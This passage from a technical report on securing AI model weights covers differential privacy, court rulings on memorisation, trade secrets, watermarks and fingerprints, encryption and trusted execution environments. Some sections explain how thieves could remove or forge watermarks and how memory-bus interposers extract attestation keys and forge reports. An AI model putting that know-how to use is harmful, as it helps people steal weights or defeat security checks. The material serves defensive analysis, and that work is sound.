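A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing a record barely changes the chance of any outcome. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

This limits membership inference. If $S$ is the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the training set", the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can find more than about 0.74 per cent of members, however much computing power it uses. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the multiplier is almost 3,000, so at the same false-positive rate the bound exceeds 100 per cent and doesn't limit the attacker at all. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees very little.

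The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to change how each training step uses the gradients. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the program computes

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The program first clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Even a very unusual record can then change the sum by no more than $C$. To hide whether any one record contributed, the program adds random noise from a bell curve with a spread of $\sigma C$ in each direction. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the developer has to add up the effect of all the steps to find the final $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also requires noise that the attacker can't predict, as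 a later section on weak generators explains.

Clipping and noise both make training less accurate. Larger batches help, because the noise is divided among more examples, but they take more computation. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google balanced accuracy against computation in what was then the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. The model has about one billion parameters, with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but Google compared the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. A company selling a general-purpose assistant would find it hard to accept such a large loss of performance.

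The guarantee also covers one sequence at a time. If the same secret appears in ten sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that secret can be as high as 20, which is no real protection. Developers would need to remove duplicates or calculate the guarantee per person instead of per sequence.

Encryption protects the training data only until someone gets the key or copies the weights from a machine that is running the model. After that, the thief can run every attack in this section, and the developer can't add protection to the stolen copy. The guarantee of differential privacy still holds after a theft, because no calculation on the weights can weaken it without using the training data again. But differential privacy doesn't stop a thief from using the model, so a developer who wants to protect both the investment and the people in the data needs encryption and differential privacy.

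### Do the weights contain the data?

Courts and regulators have to decide whether a file of weights counts as a copy of its training data. Developers are careful about this, and a footnote in *VaultGemma* says that memorising training data does not mean that a model "contains" a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model does contain a copy of any text that someone can extract from it, because that text has to be encoded somewhere in the weights.

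The main EU guidance on personal data in models is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, issued in December 2024. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case whether the chance that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. They must consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, so the attacks above are relevant evidence. If the chance is not insignificant, data protection law applies to the weights themselves, and a leak of the file could be a personal data breach.

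Two copyright rulings in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions. In one, the music rights organisation GEMA had sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The court ruled on 11 November that memorising the lyrics in the model and displaying them to users were both acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, had produced the lyrics. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. It was enough that they were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

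A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that users had imported into the UK by downloading it. The judge accepted that a digital file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy of the work at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

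The London and Munich rulings describe weights differently, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls them a direct contradiction. But the courts also had different evidence. In London, both sides agreed that the weights did not store the pictures, while in Munich the model produced the lyrics with little prompting. A British court might therefore reach a different result if a claimant showed that a model reproduces most of a book, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B.

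Neither ruling settled the matter. OpenAI decided to appeal, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* expects the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. In a follow-up judgment in December, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge allowed Getty to appeal because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

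In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six German songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. The court again treated memorisation in the model as copying. It compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). JPEG and MP3 files also lose some of the original's detail, but people still regard them as copies.

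## Proving who owns a set of weights

A developer whose weights have leaked needs to show that the law protects those weights and that a rival's model came from them. The GEMA and Getty cases were about a different problem, other people's work inside a model. Lawsuits, watermarks and fingerprints can help prove that weights were copied, but they don't physically prevent copying.

### Weights as trade secrets

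The Institute for Law & AI explains that under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights fit this definition well, because customers can use a model without seeing its weights. The owner doesn't have to register or publish anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. Reasonable steps would include confidentiality agreements and the restricted, logged access that RAND lists under SL1. A company that left its weights on an open server might be unable to claim them as a trade secret.

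Publishing the weights ends their trade secret protection. After a leak, the owner can still sue the thief but may have no claim against a stranger who downloads a file that is already widely available online. The law also generally allows people to study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it was made. Terms of use that forbid distillation therefore matter, and Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* lists distillation among the threats to AI trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, people in the EU have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, even when a company claims secrecy. That right does not extend to a complex explanation of the algorithm, so it is unlikely to force a company to hand over weights.

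A secret can also lose its value without leaking. In *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (2026), Evan Brown discusses a Texas appeal over methods of labelling road data for self-driving trucks. These methods may be much less useful for newer kinds of model, and weights probably lose their value even faster.

The best-known recent US cases concerned AI secrets other than weights. Ding's defence argued that the documents he copied from Google were not legally trade secrets, but the jury convicted him (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In a civil suit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal confidential information, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI amend it again. She held that asking a new employee about past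 work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). An owner suing a rival company therefore has to connect it to the theft, because proving that an employee took something may not be enough.

Proving that the rival used the secret can be harder. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities without access to the defendant's systems, weights and development history. Stolen weights leave better evidence because an expert can compare the two weight files.

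### Copyright and licences

Copyright protects works that people create. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but an algorithm calculates each weight, so it is doubtful that the weights are anyone's creative work. Copyright more clearly covers the developer's source code.

On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in a dispute over a copied model, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin had trained the model to turn people in photos and videos into animated characters, using pictures that artists drew for the purpose. It accused Yiruike, the company behind the B612 app, of copying it. The court found the architecture of the two companies' models and the data in their convolutional layers highly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial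 differences. Douyin won under China's law against unfair competition, but not under copyright law. The court based its decision on Douyin's investment in the model and the commercial advantage the model gave it.

The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, where unfair-competition laws may give less protection.

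Licences matter most for weights that the developer has published, since those are no longer secret. A licence can forbid certain uses or require users to credit the developer. It works as a contract with people who accept it, but someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer may have few legal claims against that person.

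### Spelling a message with the weights

A watermark gives the owner something specific to look for. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the first one for neural networks. The owner picks a message of, say, 256 bits and a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit. The list $w$ contains numbers calculated from the weights of one layer. Bit $j$ of the message is

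$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.5, −1, 2), the message is 011, and the rows of $X$ are (1, 1, −1), (0.5, −0.5, 0.2) and (−1, 0.5, 0.4). The sums are −2.5, 1.15 and −0.2, whose signs give the bits 010. Raising the last number in $w$ from 2 to 2.6 changes the third sum to 0.04 without changing the signs of the other two, so the weights now encode 011.

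Editing a finished model like this does noticeable damage. When Uchida and colleagues forced all 256 bits into a trained image classifier, its error rate rose from 8.04 per cent to at least 10.57 per cent. They got a better result by adding a term to the loss during training:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R, \qquad E_R = -\sum_{j}\big[\,b_j \ln y_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-y_j)\,\big], \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}}$$

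$E_0$ measures the model's errors on its normal task, and $E_R$ is small when every sum has the right sign by a comfortable margin. The number $\lambda$, set to 0.01, controls how much the message counts. Training adjusts the weights while $X$ stays fixed. Many different settings of a large network's weights work well, and the extra term steers training towards one that encodes the message. The marked classifier's error rate was 7.97 per cent, about the same as the unmarked one's.

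To test a suspect model, the owner calculates $w$ from the same layer, multiplies it by $X$ and counts how many bits match. If the owner drew $X$ at random and the suspect model has nothing to do with it, each bit matches with a probability of one half. The chance of matching at least 240 of the 256 bits is then

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{256}} \sum_{k=240}^{256} \binom{256}{k} \approx 9 \times 10^{-53}$$

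or about one in $10^{52}$. An owner could test every model in existence without expecting a false match.

### Tracing a leak to one server

If every server holds the same watermark, finding it in a stolen model doesn't show where the thief got the file. Brown and colleagues designed their forensic watermark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* to record the time and place. The message has 128 bits, to which an error-correcting code adds check bits. The operator then picks $R$ weights at random from one layer and changes each of them slightly:

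$$\Delta w_r = \gamma \sum_k b_k S_{kr}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Here $b_k$ is +1 or −1 for each bit of the coded message, $S_{kr}$ is a secret random sign, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the layer's weights. To read bit $k$, the operator multiplies each chosen weight by its sign $S_{kr}$ and adds up the results. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around $\sigma\sqrt{R}$. The mark for bit $k$ adds $6b_k\sigma\sqrt{R}$, which is six times as large, so the sign of the total gives the bit.

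Brown and colleagues also adjust the changes so that, to a first approximation, they don't affect the model's performance on a sample of text. Computing the mark takes 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU once the weights and sample are loaded, so an operator could easily give every server its own mark.

After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and Brown and colleagues recovered the whole message. The margin may be thin, because a code of this size is only certain to correct about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4 per cent. The test was also mild, since the repair training in their theft experiments used about 800 times as many tokens. They do not report whether the mark survives compression, which is one of the first things the thief in their scenario would do. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A thief with copies from two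 servers could find many of the altered weights by subtracting one copy from the other.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

An owner who never added a watermark can look for a fingerprint, a trait that the weights already have. The best-known accusation based on a fingerprint came in July 2025, days after Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model. A group called HonestAGI said that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

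In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took four matrices from the attention part of each layer and calculated the standard deviation of each, a measure of how widely its numbers vary. This gave four curves for each model, with one point per layer. They put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's, which was 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

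Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

A correlation of 0.927 is suggestive, but each curve has only a few dozen points, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones would score as high. Later tests of the method gave conflicting results. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the method classified 99.6 per cent of the cases in a standard benchmark correctly. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the method also gives high scores to unrelated models, an error that would lead to a false accusation.

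HonestAGI's supporters had a second piece of evidence. Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, but a company can run its own weights with someone else's code.

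Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone build on the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices, so even a conclusive match would not have shown that Huawei broke the law. The more serious charge was that Huawei had misdescribed how it made Pangu. Training records could be much better evidence on that charge than a correlation, because a developer who started from scratch should have the random starting weights and early checkpoints.

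### A fingerprint with a measured error rate

Zhang and Goldstein's own method estimates how likely a match is to arise by chance. It compares the two models' embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of $n$ numbers. A thief can put these $n$ numbers in a different order, and if the rest of the model changes to match, its answers stay the same. The method calculates the rotation that best lines up one table with the other, then looks for the reordering closest to that rotation. The score $c$ measures how well the two agree, with $n$ as a perfect match. For unrelated models, the probability of a score this high is roughly

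$$p \approx n! \; e^{-c^2/2}$$

where $n!$ allows for the number of possible reorderings.

They tried this on a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has $n = 896$. They threw away its embeddings, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens the score was 94.5, which is not significant because even unrelated models could reach it with so many reorderings to choose from. By the end the score was 325.9, for which the formula gives a probability of about $10^{-20806}$. This figure assumes that unrelated embeddings are randomly oriented, so it is safer to read it as "not chance" than as a literal probability.

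The method detects a shared starting point. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models with the same starting weights matched even when the text differed, while models trained on the same text from different starting weights did not. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that different random starting weights leave distinct fingerprints that last through training. If two developers used the same public code, architecture and default seed, their models could therefore match even though neither developer copied the other.

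The score also works equally well in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this question for families of open models, but courts are more familiar with dated releases and checkpoints as evidence. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE under models of "unclear origin" and say their method is not meant to accuse anyone.

### Removing the evidence

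A thief can try to destroy a watermark by changing the weights. Uchida and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

| Change to the marked model | Wrong bits out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Further training, on the same or different pictures | 0 |
| Setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero | 0 |
| Setting the smallest 80% to zero | 2 |
| Adding a second watermark, where $w$ has 576 numbers | 79 |
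| Adding a second watermark, where $w$ has 1,152 numbers | 22 |
| Adding a second watermark, where $w$ has 2,304 numbers | 1 |

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) concludes that the scheme resists pruning (setting small weights to zero) but is weak against overwriting. How weak it is depends partly on how many bits the test requires to match. If overwriting leaves 79 of the mark's 256 bits wrong, 177 still match, and the model fails a test that requires 240. But an unmarked model would match that many bits less than once in a billion tries, so the owner would still have strong evidence. Putting the mark in a larger layer also helps protect it against overwriting.

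A thief can reorder a model's neurons without changing its answers. Uchida and colleagues partly allow for this by averaging over the layer's filters, so the order of those filters doesn't affect $w$. But $w$ still depends on the order of the layer's inputs, which a thief can change by reordering the filters in the layer before. The forensic watermark has a similar weakness, since it depends on the positions of the chosen weights. In both cases the owner can compare the stolen model with the original, work out how it was reordered and restore the original order before looking for the mark.

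Standard deviations don't depend on order, so reordering the weights has no effect on HonestAGI's fingerprint. Scaling them can defeat it, though. In many models, a thief can double one attention matrix in a layer and halve its partner without changing any of the model's answers. Scaling by different amounts in different layers changes the fingerprint's curves.

Zhang and Goldstein's method still works after reordering, uniform scaling or added noise. When they added noise as large as the weights themselves to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 54.1 to 26.0, about the level of guessing, but the fingerprint still gave 99 per cent of a perfect match. They acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape detection. Distillation escapes all these tests because it produces new weights.

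### Claiming someone else's model

Forging a watermark in Uchida and colleagues' scheme can be easier than removing one, because the forger doesn't need to change the model. The forger takes a published model, calculates $w$ and draws 256 random rows for $X$. About half of them will give the wrong bit. The forger corrects those rows by reversing the sign of every number in them, and now has a "secret" matrix that matches all 256 bits. *DICTION* (2022) helps to explain why this works by showing that embedding the mark is equivalent to training a simple classifier, with the rows of $X$ as the examples and the message as the labels. The forger leaves the classifier unchanged and chooses examples that already produce the right labels.

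The one-in-$10^{52}$ calculation doesn't apply to this matrix, because it assumes that nobody chose $X$ after seeing the model. An owner can prove that their own $X$ meets this assumption by publishing a hash of $X$ and the message, with a trusted date, before releasing the model. The hash keeps $X$ and the message secret until the owner discloses them in court and shows that they produce the same hash. The owner still has to draw $X$ unpredictably, as a later section explains.

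A more careful forger might publish a hash, then train a second watermark into the stolen copy. That copy would contain both watermarks, while the original would contain only the owner's, so comparing them would show which model came first.

Fingerprints have no secret matrix to forge, but an accuser can still cheat by trying many statistics and publishing the one that makes two models look alike. Choosing the test and threshold in advance, and running the same test on many unrelated models, makes this much harder. An accuser could also use the scaling trick on their own model to make two of its four curves match a rival's exactly, then claim that the rival copied it.

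### Getting hold of the suspect model

All these tests need the suspect model's weights. A court may order a company to hand them over, but the owner usually needs some evidence before asking. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that needs only queries to the suspect model and the order of the owner's training data. Models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. If the owner shuffled the data at random, and the suspect model predicts the later texts slightly better than the earlier ones, the two models probably share an origin.

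The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. With 64 million tokens of queries, the test identified OLMo, an open language model, from the order of the data in its first training pass, even though the model had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. The chance of a false match was below $10^{-10}$. For a related model that had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries and the evidence was weaker, with the chance of a false match below $10^{-4}$. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, so the test can't be used on a thief who keeps the model private.

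## Encrypting weights at rest and in use

Encryption can make stolen weights useless to a thief who doesn't also get the key, while watermarks and lawsuits help an owner only after a theft. Encryption works well for weights in storage. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker may then be able to reach the weights, the key or both.

### A key, a nonce and a tag

AES-GCM is a standard way to encrypt a file so that nobody can read it or change it unnoticed. It uses AES, a cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits with a secret key $K$. One block holds eight 16-bit weights. The software also picks a nonce $N$, a number that can be public but that it must never use twice with the same key. It encrypts block $P_i$ as

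$$C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N, i+1)$$

where $\oplus$ means flipping the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. On its own, this would let an attacker flip chosen bits of the weights, as the first section explained. AES-GCM therefore adds a 128-bit tag, computed from all $m$ encrypted blocks:

$$T = \mathrm{AES}_K(N, 1) \oplus C_1H^{m+1} \oplus \cdots \oplus C_mH^{2} \oplus \ell H, \qquad H = \mathrm{AES}_K(0)$$

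Here $\ell$ records the length of the file, and the multiplication is a special kind that always gives a 128-bit result.

A small example with ordinary arithmetic shows how the tag works. Suppose the encrypted blocks are 7 and 12, $H$ is 5, the first term is 40, and the tag is the remainder after dividing by 101. Leaving out the length, the sum is 40 + 7 × 5² + 12 × 5 = 275, so the tag is 73. If an attacker changes the 12 to 13, the correct tag becomes 78. The attacker would have to raise the tag by exactly $H$, which is secret. With the real 128-bit numbers, a forgery has at most about one chance in $2^{96}$ of passing, even for the largest file.

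That maximum file size is about 69 GB, so the software has to split a 140 GB model into at least three parts, each with its own nonce and tag. It should also include the part's number and the model's version when it computes each tag. Otherwise an attacker could swap two parts or restore an old version without invalidating any tag.

A tag doesn't replace a signature, because anyone who can check the tag has the key and could have made the file. The tag therefore can't prove to outsiders that the file came from the developer. The protection also fails if the software repeats a nonce or the attacker can guess the key, as the next section explains.

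The encryption key is usually 32 bytes long, which is too small for any upload limit to block. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to decrypt it.

### Releasing the key to a machine that can prove what it is running

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights in main memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs in a similar way.

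Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server without trusting the company's staff. The procedure, called remote attestation, goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer's key server sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software in the protected virtual machine and signs it, together with the random number, using a key that only a genuine chip should have. The GPU signs a report that it is in its own protected mode.
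3. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the hash matches the approved software.
4. If everything matches, it sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, and the GPU's driver encrypts them again with AES-GCM for the journey to the GPU.

*C8s* (2026) describes a design for clusters of such machines in which the GPU's report is part of a combined report. Trust in the combined report starts with the main processor, so an attacker who can forge the processor's signature undermines the whole arrangement.

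Sources disagree on whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they do, but leave this memory out of their list of the connections that Nvidia encrypts. Jain and colleagues say that the chips they describe don't encrypt it. If the memory is unencrypted, protecting the weights depends on the GPU blocking outside access and on high-bandwidth memory being hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor.

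### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models with the protection on and off on a server with eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. The protection cut output by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software and settings. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

Much of the avoidable loss in output comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step, so encryption added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut output by a third. Software that groups the commands avoids most of this delay. On a single GPU, grouping them and applying Nvidia's software patches reduced the loss to under 1 per cent.

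Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows some kinds of work more than others. A model with 229 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs, lost about 14 per cent of its speed when its answers were 256 tokens long, but about 1 per cent when they were 2,048 tokens long. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower.

Loading slows down far more. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, 140 GB would take between 14 and 40 seconds to reach a GPU, instead of about three seconds without encryption. The delay hardly matters for a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but it matters for a service that often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) mentions an earlier study that found switching was faster without the protection.

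### Attacks through the memory slots

The encryption that TEEs use for main memory is weaker than AES-GCM. It has no nonce that changes with each write, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two attacks disclosed in 2025. Intel's SGX for personal computers used to vary the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Server chips omit this variation so that they can protect up to a terabyte.

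An attacker can exploit the weakness by fitting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Two attacks that do this are WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham (Intel, 2025). Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at between $50 and $1,000. Both attacks targeted DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the newer DDR5, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to interfere with DDR5 traffic as well as record it.

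| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
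| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Makes chosen writes disappear | Old data in place of new; forged TDX attestation |

TEE.fail shows how someone can get a secret out of memory without breaking the encryption. To sign an attestation report, Intel's software picks a secret number $k$ and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records what each entry looks like when encrypted, then recognises the entries as the software uses them. Each match reveals four bits of $k$. The signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

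$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the report, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the signing key. An attacker who knows $k$ can calculate $d$ from a single signature.

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They had to modify the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the memory module they were watching. The server was fully up to date, and Intel's checks rated it as trusted. They used the server's key to sign false reports, which they combined with a genuine Nvidia report from another computer. Their programs then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

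For a model developer, this is worse than a leak from one server. An attacker could buy a genuine machine, extract its signing key at home and use that key to request the weights. The key server would receive valid signatures and the right hash, then send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker can read everything.

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, a guarantee that data is the latest version. Its interposer introduces an error into a write command, which makes the memory module discard the write, and suppresses the alarm that would alert the processor. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly. Researchers used this to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The interposer takes minutes to install and works at full memory speed, but the attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX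 and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD say their server TEEs were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. Its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. On its newer Xeon processors, Intel recommends an integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no update can change the encryption in existing chips.

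This position is reasonable for a company that owns its data centre and trusts everyone who enters it, but less reassuring for a developer trying to keep out states and insiders. KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. RAND includes confidential computing among its measures against leading state-backed groups, but physical access is one route those groups can use.

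Developers can at least prevent the attack that uses a machine bought elsewhere, by having the key server accept only individually listed processors in known, guarded buildings. Checking only the software is not enough. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar could redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a malicious one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped this.

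Some recent attacks need no physical access. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor reroutes the AMD security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These attacks are harder for AMD to dismiss than physical ones, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the hypervisor.

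Attackers can also extract information from a TEE that is working as designed. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses research in which a cloud host inferred private data from a program's pattern of memory accesses. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory.

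TEEs still make theft harder, because an intruder who controls the operating system also needs an interposer or a flaw in the processor's design.

### Disguising the part outside the TEE

Phones and factory machines may have only a small TEE, too slow to run a whole model. It is faster to run a few steps inside the TEE and leave the heavy multiplication to an ordinary chip, which stores the weights in obfuscated form.

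The small layer in the first section has the rows (0.5, −1, 2) and (1.5, 0, −0.5). Software in the TEE could swap the rows and then multiply them by two secret numbers, 2 and 3, so that the ordinary chip stores (3, 0, −1) and (1.5, −3, 6). After the chip multiplies these by the input, the TEE divides the results by the same numbers, puts them back in order and finishes the layer. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the ordinary chip would do 67 million multiplications and the TEE only 8,192 divisions.

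This disguise is weak if the secret model is a further-trained version of a public one. Multiplying a row by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Suppose the matching rows in the public model are (0.4, −1, 2.1) and (1.5, 0.1, −0.5). The stored row (1.5, −3, 6) points in almost the same direction as the first public row and is about 2.9 times as long. Dividing the stored row by 2.9 gives (0.52, −1.03, 2.07), which is within 4 per cent of the secret row. Brown and colleagues found that a more complicated disguise, the scheme that keeps changing a model's attention matrices, can fail too.

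In the filter-swapping scheme by Goldstein and colleagues, each bit of the key decides whether to swap one pair of filters from a list that can be public, and all layers share the key. The scheme withstood two attempts to find the key, one by brute force and one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly improves its best guesses. They also tried swapping only rows or columns within filters, which disturbs the model less and might keep a thief from noticing that the model is locked. But with keys of up to 64 bits, this lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so the stolen model would work almost as well without the key.

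### Encrypting twenty weights per layer

Some experimental chips do their calculations inside memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so anyone who steals such a chip could read the weights from it. Encrypting all the weights after each use would be slow and would wear out the memory. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes changing only the weights that matter most.

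Their method computes the gradient of the loss $J$, as the bit-flip search does, and picks the $N$ weights in each layer with the largest gradients. It then shifts each of them by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the model worse:

$$\tilde w = w + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}\right)$$

The key lists the position and direction of each shift. The chip subtracts the shifts from each layer just before using it and shifts the weights again afterwards, which adds only a few microseconds at startup. With $N = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shifts cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, an image classifier, from 77.4 to 0.1 per cent. The changed weights stay within the normal range, so they don't stand out.

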